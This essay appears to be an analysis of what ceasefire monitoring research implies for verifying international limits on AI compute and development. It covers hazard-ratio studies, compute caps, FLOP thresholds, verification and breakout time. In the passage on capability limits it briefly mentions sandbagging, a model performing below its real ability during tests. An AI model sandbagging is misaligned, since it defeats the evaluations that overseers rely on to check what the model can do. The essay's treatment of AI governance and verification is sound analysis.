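# Lessons from ceasefire monitoring for verifying international limits on AI development

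## What ceasefire monitors do and what AI verifiers would have to do

Ceasefire monitors continually observe and report how warring parties behave after agreeing to stop fighting. This was the core task of the first United Nations peacekeeping missions, in the Middle East and South Asia in the 1940s and 1950s, and regional organisations and specially created missions do it today. The parties distrust each other, usually with good reason, but have agreed to let outsiders watch them. States that wanted to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would face a related problem, because each would want to know whether its rivals were keeping to the limit and none would simply take a rival's word for it. Nobody has yet policed such an agreement, which is why the long record of ceasefire missions is of interest.

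A ceasefire is an arrangement in which parties to a conflict commit to stop fighting from a set time, either temporarily or permanently. Some ceasefires are part of a full peace agreement, and others are pauses of an hour or a day. Verjee (2025), in *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*, notes that the war in Bosnia had at least 68 ceasefires.

Monitoring means watching how the parties behave in general. Verification is a technical check of whether a party has met one specific obligation, such as pulling back its heavy weapons or locking down an air base. PILPG's *Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring*, a training note, assigns verification to a small team of experts, usually soldiers, and monitoring to a much larger force that can include civilians and the parties' own people. Practitioners often use the two words interchangeably, and a mission's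 name is a poor guide to which job it does. The American envoy Richard Holbrooke preferred "verification" for the mission in Kosovo because he thought it was the more robust word.

Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset*, counted 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts across 66 countries between 1989 and 2020, ranging from verbal promises by one side to detailed written agreements. About a third of the 2,107 ceasefires in an earlier version of the data, which covered 1989–2018, formally provided for monitoring. The share that had monitors was probably lower because, as Verjee points out, some of the planned missions were never set up.

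### A mission from mandate to response

If two armies agree to pull their artillery back fifteen kilometres from the front line and invite an outside organisation to watch, the work starts with a mandate. The mandate sets out what the monitors may look at, where they may go and to whom they report. PILPG warns that parties tend to want a narrow mandate that covers only certain kinds of military action and leaves out the protection of civilians. Researchers disagree about how much the wording matters. Some hold that explicit mandates work best, while others have found that the conflict around a mission shapes how monitors interpret their job more than the text does. According to Verjee, monitors in Ukraine understood the same mandate in competing ways, and the mission lost coherence.

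Then the organisation has to recruit staff and get them there. Many come from armies or police forces, even in civilian missions, and missions often run short of staff, transport, training or protection. PILPG believes a rushed or imposed mission can do more harm than good, because the parties end up using it to blame each other.

Monitors can see only what they can reach, and they can't watch every gun position day and night, so missions add cameras, drones, acoustic sensors and satellite images. In the invented case, a patrol might find three howitzers twelve kilometres from the line, inside the strip that both armies promised to clear. Whether this observation amounts to a violation depends on the text of the agreement, and how serious a violation it is depends partly on why the guns are there.

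The patrol then reports what it found. Reporting is the most common monitoring practice, but missions differ in how often they report and whether they publish their reports or share them only with the parties. During the South Sudan peace process, in which Verjee advised the mediators, there were debates over whether to publicise the first mission's findings at all. A published report reaches foreign governments that can put pressure on the violator, while a private one may let a commander withdraw the howitzers without losing face.

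A joint commission, made up of representatives of the parties, may then take up the incident. One side complains, the other explains or denies, and they may agree on what should happen to the guns. PILPG considers this step important because in it the parties begin to take joint responsibility for their own security. An international mission that works without the parties can weaken that responsibility.

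The last step is responding to violations. All ceasefires have them, according to the same training note, so the practical question is how to respond to an incident without bringing down the whole process. Monitors mostly supply information, and whether the violator faces any consequences depends on what the other party, the mediators and outside governments do with it.

### Why watching should help

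Most later research on ceasefires builds on the work of the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, who studied wars between states. According to Verjee's summary, the researchers who followed her credit monitoring with three effects.

Monitoring makes violations riskier. A violator may lose the goodwill of allies or donors if a credible outsider documents the breach, but faces few consequences if nobody can prove it.

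Monitors also distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks. A nervous soldier might fire, or a unit might keep fighting because it never received the order to stop, and the other side might mistake this for the start of an offensive and shoot back. If monitors can quickly establish what happened, both sides have a reason to hold their fire.

Monitoring also makes cheating harder to hide, which affects honest parties as well as dishonest ones. A party that fears a secret build-up across the ceasefire line is under pressure to start its own, and reliable reports that there is none relieve that pressure.

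Statistical studies find that ceasefires with monitors tend to last longer, but they leave it unclear which of these effects, if any, is responsible. All three depend on more information calming the parties, but a clear view of the other side may instead confirm their worst suspicions. Verjee argues that monitoring can itself provoke violations. A party may open fire to find out what the monitors can detect, or to see whether anyone abroad reacts to their reports. The argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that an extra observer can do no harm.

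The underlying difficulty is what political scientists call the commitment problem. Two parties may both prefer a working ceasefire to renewed war and still fail to keep one, because neither can bind itself to keep complying once it would gain from a breach, and neither can prove that it intends to comply. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Suppose each side gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat, while a side that cheats alone gets 5 and leaves the other with −2. Each side then does better by cheating, whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than −2. So both cheat and each gets 1, when each could have had 3.

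When monitors catch a cheater with probability *p*, and anyone caught faces a penalty *c*, the average penalty for cheating is *p* × *c*. If its partner complies, a side does better to comply once *p* × *c* exceeds 2, the difference between 5 and 3. If its partner cheats, *p* × *c* must exceed 3, the difference between 1 and −2. With even odds of detection and a penalty of 5, the average penalty is 2.5, which is between these thresholds. Each side will then comply if it expects the other to comply, and cheat if it expects the other to cheat.

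A moderate penalty therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The outcome also depends on what the parties believe about each other, and credible reports can change those beliefs. Better detection would also help. With a 70 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 3.5, and each party does better by complying whatever the other does. Agreeing to monitoring is also some evidence of good faith, because a party that planned to cheat would have more to lose by letting monitors in.

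### What an AI agreement might limit

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust its billions of internal numbers until it performs well. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. Using the finished model is called inference, and it runs on much the same chips. "Compute" usually means the chips and the processing they do.

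The computation used in training is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the seconds they run, times the share of their top speed that they actually reach. Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40 percent of it for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Five thousand of these chips reach the same total in 200 days. A FLOP threshold is a rule that applies once a run passes a stated total, so an inspector who has only counted the chips cannot tell whether a run has crossed it.

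Most proposals nevertheless start with chips. AI development needs compute, data and algorithms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the University of Oxford and other institutions, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to control in a way others can check, because it is the only physical one.

States could set at least four kinds of limit. The simplest is a compute cap, a ceiling on how many chips or how much processing capacity a country or company may have. Checking a compute cap would be the closest equivalent to counting howitzers under a ceasefire.

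A training threshold would instead forbid any single run above a certain number of FLOP, or require permission for it. Verifiers would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. A developer might spread one run over several sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this will soon be possible with little loss of efficiency, in which case the rules would have to cover small data centres too. They also assume that algorithms may improve fast, so that a fixed threshold would permit more capable models over time.

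A capability limit addresses that directly by restricting what a model is able to do, such as carrying out a cyberattack or designing its own successor without human help. But someone has to measure these abilities, and tests can miss some of them. A model may also perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

The fourth kind is a pause, which stops some class of development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can do that work safely.

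Whichever limit states chose, verifiers would have to establish two things. The first is that the computing a state has declared complies with the limit. Harack and colleagues describe a Prover, who tries to demonstrate compliance, and a Verifier, who examines the evidence. In a mutual agreement, each state plays both parts. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a Prover might have to show that certain chips are running only inference, or that a training run follows code and data the parties have agreed on. The Prover would want to do this without handing over the model, customers' data or military secrets. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in saying this is feasible, but the Oxford group also thinks it is. In July 2025 the group judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years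 of serious work.

Verifiers would also have to establish that no computing has gone undeclared, which is harder in principle because it means proving a negative. A perfect inspection of ten data centres is worth little if an eleventh is running somewhere else. Satellites and intelligence services can detect the broad outline of a country's investment in chips and power supply, but they cannot reliably tell what the computers in a given building are calculating.

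### Where politics stood in December 2026

No binding international limit on AI compute or capabilities existed in December 2026, but demand for the means to enforce one had grown during the year, including within the industry. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the full text. The signers described the commitment problem: every company and every country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that leads to their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,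 signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. The signers did not ask any company to slow down at that point, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised the same difficulty on 16 September, saying that voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That month, technology executives convened by President Donald Trump signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

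The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six states and ten companies, and more governments joined later. The signers promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and better sharing of information about serious incidents. The developers among them also promised ways to shut down their models. The signers set no common risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian version omits it.

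Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks as he closed a summit in Barbados. He wanted member states to develop it within a year and to put credible, independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) lists shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models among the elements he named. He did not include a ceiling on compute or capabilities. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December.

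## Statistical evidence on which provisions reduce violations

In calling for independent oversight, Guterres assumes that oversight changes how states behave. Political scientists have tested a version of that assumption on ceasefires by comparing how long agreements with different provisions held. Their results conflict. In one study of civil wars, ceasefires with compliance mechanisms had about half the risk of ending that bare ceasefires had. In another study, a clause providing for monitors made no detectable difference.

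### How to measure the life of a ceasefire

Comparing the average duration of ceasefires is misleading when some are still holding. If a researcher stops collecting data at the end of 2019, a ceasefire that began at the start of 2017 and is still intact has lasted three years, but its final duration is unknown. Excluding it discards a success, and recording it as three years treats it as a failure. Survival analysis, best known from medical trials in which some patients outlive the study, counts it as a ceasefire that did not fail during the three years it was observed, when it could have failed on any day.

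These methods estimate a hazard, the risk that a ceasefire ends at a given moment if it has held until then. The civil-war studies use a version that the statistician David Cox devised in 1972:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can follow any pattern over time. Each *x* describes a feature of the ceasefire (for example, 1 if it provides for monitoring and 0 if it doesn't), and the researcher estimates each coefficient *b*. If two ceasefires differ only in the monitoring clause, dividing the hazard of the one with monitoring by the hazard of the one without cancels everything except exp(*b*), the hazard ratio. A coefficient of 0 gives a ratio of 1, meaning no difference. A coefficient of −0.7 gives about 0.5, or half the risk at any moment, and +0.7 gives about 2, or double the risk.

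A clause that halves the risk of failure at each moment cuts total failures by less than half. In this model, the share of ceasefires still holding with the clause equals the share still holding without it, raised to the power of the hazard ratio. If 30 percent of ceasefires without monitoring survive three months and the hazard ratio is 0.5, then 0.30^0.5, or 55 percent, of those with monitoring survive as long, and failures drop from 70 percent to 45 percent.

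### Wars between states

Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, used hazard analysis to study what keeps peace after wars between states. She expected agreements to help through much the same three effects that later researchers credit to monitoring. She also addressed the serious objection that states sign strong agreements when peace would have lasted anyway, so the agreements themselves add nothing.

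Fortna controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder to keep, including how decisive the victory was, how much the war cost and how the two sides compared in strength. Stronger agreements were still associated with more durable peace. Demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions for resolving disputes were particularly important. In *Peace Time* (2004), she concludes that strong agreements markedly reduce the risk of another war, even between the deadliest enemies.

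Failure here means a return to war. An exchange of fire that both armies contain does not count, so her results concern whether incidents escalate more than whether they happen. None of the four measures is purely monitoring. Peacekeepers watch, but they also put soldiers between the armies, and a guarantor threatens to respond to a breach. Governments willing to accept one of these measures may well accept several, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

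Her controls only partly answer the counterargument. Historians can estimate casualties and compare armies, but it is much harder to measure whether a government privately meant to keep its word, which is the variable the sceptic cares about most.

### Civil wars, with deaths as the measure

Clayton and Sticher built their theory in *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* (2021) around the parties' intentions. They sorted written civil-war ceasefires from 1990 to 2019 into three classes. A cessation of hostilities is only an arrangement to stop fighting. A preliminary ceasefire adds compliance mechanisms such as monitoring. A definitive ceasefire provides for fighters to demobilise and is tied to a settlement of the issues the war was about.

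The full tables are in Sticher (2021), *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts*, a doctoral thesis that includes the joint work. The main analysis covers 190 ceasefires, 147 of which ended during the period, and leaves out local truces and one-sided declarations. A ceasefire counted as ended when battle deaths passed a threshold (25 in the main version) or when the parties replaced it with a new ceasefire. The controls were democracy, population, income per head, whether the war was about control of the government, the number of conflicts in the country, the number of warring pairs, the presence of peacekeepers, and violence in the previous month.

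At any given moment, preliminary ceasefires, which include compliance mechanisms, were about half as likely to end as bare cessations of hostilities (coefficient −0.743, hazard ratio 0.48). Definitive ceasefires were less than a third as likely to end (coefficient −1.224, hazard ratio 0.29). Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

However, 74 of the 147 ceasefires that ended were replaced by new ones rather than breaking down. Replacement is often a sign of success, because a successful preliminary ceasefire is almost always followed by a definitive one. Sticher therefore also ran the analysis with only the 73 endings in violence counted as failures. The ratio for preliminary ceasefires was then 0.50, practically the same as before. The ratio for definitive ceasefires rose to 0.43, and their advantage over preliminary ones was no longer statistically significant. Sticher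 points out that this method is biased against definitive ceasefires, because they rarely have a successor that would keep them from being counted as failures.

The estimate for compliance mechanisms holds up under other changes to the analysis. Sticher added local truces, dropped time-limited ones, followed every ceasefire for no more than a year, counted civilian deaths, and tried a different survival model. In every version that keeps the three classes, the ratio stays between about 0.44 and 0.60. A test of the assumption that the ratio is constant over time found no problem.

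By contrast, the effect of peacekeeping in Sticher's main model is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a coefficient of 0.039 and a hazard ratio of 1.04. This is in tension with Fortna's result for wars between states. It also differs from *Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace*, an analysis of 34 comprehensive peace agreements signed since the Cold War, which credits peacekeeping with prolonging peace. Force size may explain part of the difference. When Sticher replaced the presence of peacekeepers with the size of the force, larger forces were associated with a lower hazard, but the table doesn't show how much lower because it rounds the coefficient per soldier to zero.

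A definitive ceasefire may or may not provide for monitoring, so another model in the thesis includes monitoring as a separate variable and adds an interaction term, an extra coefficient that applies only when a ceasefire is both monitored and definitive. The coefficients are −0.828 for monitoring, −1.790 for a definitive ceasefire and +1.416 for the combination. Adding the coefficients that apply to each type of ceasefire gives the following ratios.

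| Type of ceasefire | Sum of coefficients | Hazard ratio against a bare ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| Not definitive, no monitoring | 0 | 1.00 |
| Not definitive, monitoring | −0.828 | 0.44 |
| Definitive, no monitoring | −1.790 | 0.17 |
| Definitive, monitoring | −1.202 | 0.30 |

Monitoring is associated with a hazard less than half as high in the first pair of rows, but with a higher hazard in the second. The difference in the second pair is −0.828 + 1.416, or +0.588, which makes the hazard of a monitored definitive ceasefire 1.8 times that of an unmonitored one. The interaction term is significant, so monitoring probably has a different association in the two settings, but the three coefficients alone can't show whether the 1.8 differs reliably from 1.

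Sticher suggests a selection effect, in which monitoring clauses go to unusual cases, and doesn't conclude that monitors undermine peace agreements. Parties may write monitoring into the ceasefire itself when they expect trouble, and otherwise leave it to the general committee that oversees the peace agreement. If so, some of the "unmonitored" definitive ceasefires were in fact monitored, and the comparison partly reflects how much trouble the parties expected.

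The same thesis gives reason to suspect the opposite distortion for ceasefires earlier in a war. Sticher distinguishes three situations. A leader who still hopes to win may call a ceasefire to rearm, and will refuse monitors because they make rearming harder. A leader who has accepted the idea of a settlement but wants better terms has reason to keep a truce to show strength and discipline, but may find monitoring too slow and expensive to set up. A leader who wants an agreement soon fears that an accident will ruin it, and will accept monitors to prevent one.

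The parties who accept monitoring are therefore disproportionately those who already want the shooting to stop. The ratio of 0.48 reflects both that difference in intentions and any effect of the monitors, and the regression cannot separate the two. Sticher believes that both are real. The thesis's evidence for a separate effect of monitoring is suggestive, but it comes from a counterfactual study of a single episode in the Colombian peace talks.

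### Civil wars, with the first shot as the measure

Park (2023), in *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war cease-fire agreements?*, studied 50 agreements from 1989 to 2008 that have English texts. The parties signed 35 during the war, 5 as it ended and 10 afterwards. Park's measure of failure is much stricter than a count of deaths, because a ceasefire fails on the first day that a signatory's forces take part in violence, as long as the report of it doesn't rest on the other side's word alone.

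Park also reports two sets of results, one counting time from the signing and the other from the date the ceasefire took effect, because these dates differed in 24 of the 50 agreements. In 31 percent of the agreements that the parties eventually broke, they acted against the terms after signing but before the ceasefire took effect. A researcher who counts from the signing will record these acts as violations of a ceasefire that hasn't begun.

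The main question was whether agreements should be flexible. Some scholars of trade and international law hold that escape clauses and room to renegotiate make states more willing to cooperate, because a government under temporary pressure can relax a commitment without abandoning the whole agreement. Park doubted that this works in a civil war. The argument assumes that the parties will deal with each other many times, which may not be true in a civil war because a rebel group that has handed in its weapons may not survive a single betrayal. Terms left open to renegotiation also give each side a reason to seize an advantage before the next round of talks.

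To test this, Park scored each agreement from 0 to 5. An agreement earned one point each for a procedure to amend particular terms, a procedure to amend the whole agreement, planned talks on unfinished details, planned negotiations on new issues, and *lacking* a statement that it was legally binding. Park separately recorded whether a third party was to enforce the agreement, whether third parties had only a lesser role such as monitoring and verification, and whether the parties were to set up a joint committee. Park controlled for armed groups that hadn't signed, democracy, the number of signatories, the type of war and whether the parties signed after the war.

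The table gives the results from the effective date with all provisions in the model. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from Park's standard errors, and they show roughly which ratios are compatible with the data.

| Provision or circumstance | Hazard ratio | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional flexibility provision | 1.46 | 1.11–1.92 |
| Third-party enforcement | 0.26 | 0.05–1.37 |
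| Third-party monitoring or other non-enforcement role | 0.90 | 0.46–1.80 |
| Joint committee | 0.94 | 0.47–1.91 |
| Signed after the war | 0.31 | 0.12–0.78 |

Each flexibility provision is associated with a 46 percent higher hazard, or 32 percent higher when time is measured from signature, though the evidence for the second estimate is weaker. Park infers that rigid ceasefires are better, but the makeup of the flexibility score suggests a narrower conclusion. Of the 104 points scored by the 50 agreements, 41 were for lacking a binding statement, 41 for planning talks of either kind, and only 22 for amendment procedures. The score therefore largely measures unresolved issues and weak commitment. The parties to the Liberian ceasefire of June 2003, for example, gave themselves thirty days to seek a comprehensive peace agreement. They had yet to settle the main issues of the war, and that alone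 could explain why a ceasefire did not last. Park tried to account for this by controlling for whether the war was over, and warns against treating the relationship as causal.

The enforcement result is also uncertain. Without flexibility in the model, a promise of third-party enforcement lowers the hazard by 78 percent from signature and by 79 percent from the effective date, but both figures are only marginally significant. (The article's text gives the first a p-value below 0.01, but its table gives one below 0.1, which agrees with the standard error.) Once flexibility is included, the estimates are no longer significant, and Park writes that the effect disappears. But the estimated reductions are still 70 and 74 percent, with the same large margin of error, so it is more accurate to say that the data were never good enough to estimate the effect precisely.

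Park's estimate for monitoring is similarly imprecise. The central estimate is a reduction in the hazard of about 10 percent, but the range runs from less than half the hazard to nearly double. Clayton and Sticher's figure of 0.48 for compliance mechanisms falls just inside that range. Park's result is therefore not evidence that monitors are useless, and it is compatible with the view that they work.

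Joint committees look worse in the raw record than in the regression. The parties violated 90 percent of the agreements that provided for one, and half of those violations came within 11 days of the agreement taking effect. They violated half of the agreements with enforcement provisions, usually within about a month. Park couldn't tell whether any committee had met or any enforcer had arrived by then. In many cases there must have been little time for either, so the study tests whether providing for such a body in the text deters the first violation, not how well a working committee handles later ones. The University of Notre Dame team behind the Peace Accords Matrix, a database on how parties carry out peace agreements, wants monitors ready on the first day of a ceasefire or close to it, because missions that start late lose relevance (Quaranto, Echavarria Alvarez and colleagues 2025).

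### Small clashes and large breakdowns

Studies may disagree about monitoring partly because they measure failure differently. If monitors help mainly by keeping an accidental shot from setting off a wider exchange, they will look ineffective in a study that counts a ceasefire as failed at the first shot and effective in one that does so only after 25 deaths.

The two measures can give very different results, as the end of Colombia's war with the FARC rebels shows. In July 2015 the FARC declared a ceasefire and the two sides agreed to reduce the violence. Sticher lists every clash between them that killed a combatant from 12 July 2015 to 30 November 2016. There were four, with five deaths in all, the first on 21 July 2015. By Park's rule, the ceasefire would have failed on that day if a source other than the army confirmed the clash, but by the 25-death rule it was still holding sixteen months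 later.

A claim that circulates in policy debates fits this explanation well. *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* (August 2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that outside monitors tend to reduce large-scale violence but not minor clashes. It adds that most ceasefires have minor failures within 10 days, while larger ones tend to come between day 65 and day 193. Its only stated support is "historical analysis". Two months later, CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* repeated the claim and cited the same support. Neither piece identifies the study or the sample, or says where the line between minor and major falls, so readers cannot check the claim. The 10-day figure is close to Park's 11 days, but Park's figure is for agreements with joint committees, and the two may not be independent.

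Other evidence counts against the explanation. Clayton and Sticher redrew their survival curves with a threshold of a single battle death, which is much closer to Park's measure. After three months, almost 70 percent of bare cessations of hostilities had ended, against 50 percent of preliminary ceasefires and 30 percent of definitive ones. Under the rule about powers given earlier, those rounded shares imply hazard ratios of about 0.58 and 0.30, not far from the 0.48 and 0.29 of the main model. If monitoring helped only by containing clashes, the advantage of preliminary ceasefires should have faded much more. Some of the disagreement with Park must therefore have another source, and the obvious candidates are the small sample and differences in the variables. Clayton and Sticher compare whole classes of ceasefire, each with its own typical motives, while Park tries to isolate single clauses.

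Researchers on the Peace Accords Matrix, a Notre Dame project, also use a demanding definition of breakdown, and they too find a benefit. Quaranto and colleagues report that built-in safeguards, such as third-party monitoring and verification, can raise the success rate of agreements within states by more than 29 percent, where success means no return to fighting in the first five years. They don't say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If half of all agreements would have lasted five years anyway, a relative increase would raise the share to about 65 percent, while an increase in percentage points would raise it to about 79 percent. The estimate also covers safeguards other than monitoring. Notre Dame has a stake in the result because it is itself a monitor, with a team of 30 following the 578 commitments in Colombia's 2016 peace agreement.

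### Who gets monitors, and how many cases there are

An invented example shows how badly selection can mislead. Of 100 ceasefires, half are easy and half are hard. Easy ones fail 20 percent of the time, with or without monitors. Hard ones fail 60 percent of the time without monitors and 40 percent with them. If monitors go to 40 hard cases and 10 easy ones, 18 of the 50 monitored ceasefires fail and only 14 of the 50 unmonitored ones, so monitoring looks harmful. If they go to 10 hard cases and 40 easy ones, the failures are 12 and 26, and monitoring appears to more than halve them. In both scenarios, monitoring actually prevents a third of the failures in hard cases and none in easy ones.

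Sticher's work suggests that both patterns occur, at different stages of a war. During the fighting, parties who mean to cheat refuse monitors, which makes monitoring look more effective than it is. After a settlement, the worried parties may be the ones who insist on including monitoring in the agreement, which makes it look less effective than it is. Controls for democracy, population or recent violence remove some of the distortion, but not the part that comes from the parties' private intentions. Assigning monitors at random would address that part, but no mediator will do this for the sake of research.

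The small number of ceasefire failures also limits what these studies can detect. Precision in survival analysis depends more on how many ceasefires end than on how many researchers observe. In the simplest case, with two equal groups, a standard formula puts the number of failures needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at about 31.4 / (ln HR)², where HR is the hazard ratio. Detecting a provision that halves the hazard takes about 65 failures, and detecting one that lowers it by a fifth takes about 630. Park, with 50 agreements, could have missed even a halving. Clayton and Sticher's 73 violent failures are just enough to detect a halving but far too few for smaller effects. The large effects that reach significance in samples of this size are also likely to be overestimates, since smaller estimates would not have been significant.

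More data would help, but the number of cases is limited. In *Why Peace endures*, Caplan (2017) applies a hazard model to every country that has had peace after a civil war since 1990, so researchers who want a larger sample have to include earlier cases or wait for more wars to end. Even the longer record from 1945 to 2013 includes only 105 countries that had a civil war, 59 of which relapsed into violent conflict at least once.

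The best-supported finding is that ceasefires with a package of compliance mechanisms last longer than those that rely on promises alone. This result holds under many changes of method, and Fortna found a similar pattern in wars between states, using different data and different controls. Part of the difference reflects the intentions of the parties who accept such mechanisms. The studies provide little basis for ranking individual provisions, so they do not support preferring a joint commission to a demilitarised zone, or the reverse. The adverse result for monitored definitive ceasefires comes from one interaction term with a plausible innocent explanation, and is too weak to count as evidence of harm.

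All the civil-war estimates are also based on the text of agreements, and some of the monitoring missions promised in those texts never deployed. If undeployed missions have no effect, averaging them with working ones makes the estimates understate how much a working mission helps. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because parties that accept monitors tend to have good intentions already. Nobody has measured the size of either bias, and the studies all concern armed conflict, which is very different from computing.

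## How far evidence about fighting carries over to computing

Ceasefire researchers count battle deaths or look for the first shot, but an agreement to limit AI development would produce neither. So nobody can apply a hazard ratio from a civil war to data centres. The reasons monitoring helps might still carry over, but only where rivals who limit computing face the same problems as rivals who stop shooting.

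### What the two situations share

Distrust is the obvious feature that ceasefires and limits on AI development share. Harack and colleagues assume that a state will cheat whenever it can get away with it, even while trying to prove that it complies.

The gains from cheating first also have the same structure as in a ceasefire. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values behind these payoffs, but the argument depends only on their order, which is plausible.

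Accidents can look like cheating in computing as well. A company might cross a threshold because it miscounted the operations in a training run, and a rival that found out would have to guess whether it was a mistake. The United States and China have begun to prepare for misunderstandings of this general kind. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

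A government also depends on subordinates it doesn't fully control. In a ceasefire these are local commanders and militias. In computing they would be company managers, engineers and, increasingly, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

Finally, both arrangements need the parties' continuing consent. Ceasefire monitors leave when a party stops letting them in. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes as perhaps the closest precedent, allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. The great powers would probably insist on a similar right to withdraw from an AI agreement.

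### Seeing a violation

People near a front line see and hear shelling, and it leaves craters. A data centre draws power and gives off heat whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The same general-purpose chips can do either, as Harack and colleagues explain, so states could not rely on satellites and intelligence alone. States could do so for a long time in nuclear arms control, where every agreement on nuclear weapons before 1987 relied on satellites and other national means. An AI agreement would need intrusive inspection from the start, which makes it harder to reach.

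The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years to check what left it, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). Those inspectors could resolve doubts by measuring something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent, because researchers cannot yet examine a model and produce evidence of its dangers that all experts would accept. This objection is stronger against capability limits than against compute caps, which inspectors would check mostly by counting chips. Promises about conduct are even harder to check. In November 2026 Donald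 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Inspectors who can see what the chips are doing may also see military plans or trade secrets. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. A ceasefire party that turns monitors away invites suspicion, but a state might refuse access to its data centres to protect its secrets while still keeping to the limit, so its refusal would be ambiguous evidence.

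In one respect, computing is easier to monitor than a front line. A ceasefire mission cannot account for every rifle and mortar shell, but advanced chips can be counted and come from very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. Each chip that inspectors account for is one fewer available to a hidden project, so accurate records limit how much cheating can go undetected, provided nobody is making chips in secret.

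### Breakout time

A forbidden training run is harder to undo than a ceasefire violation. An army can pull back its howitzers or retake a lost village, but a state that agrees to delete a trained model may keep a copy of the file. Penalties can punish the violator but can't restore the earlier balance. Monitors would therefore have to discover a forbidden run before it finishes, or at least before the violator has used the model.

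Breakout time is how long a violator needs to turn a breach into a decisive advantage. In nuclear verification, it means the time a state would take to build a weapon, and it affects how often inspectors have to visit. A demilitarised zone similarly gives a defender time, because an attacking army has to cross it first. In computing, breakout time would depend heavily on how many chips the agreement left in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that a country with chips might break out quickly, whereas one that first had to rebuild a dismantled supply chain might need a decade or more. Its draft agreement still leaves the chips in place, under monitoring, so that people can keep using existing AI.

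A state could break the rule long before it gained a decisive advantage. The same draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would pass that limit in about three days. But many existing models already took somewhat more computation than that, so a state would have to continue well past the limit to gain an advantage. It would reach that point sooner each year if algorithms kept improving, and the draft cites a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds annually. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

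Gan estimates how the time available to respond might change during a pause. A follower starts six months behind the leader, and both stop. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research at speed *a*, and by absorbing what the leader already knows, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. At constant speeds, it draws level after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

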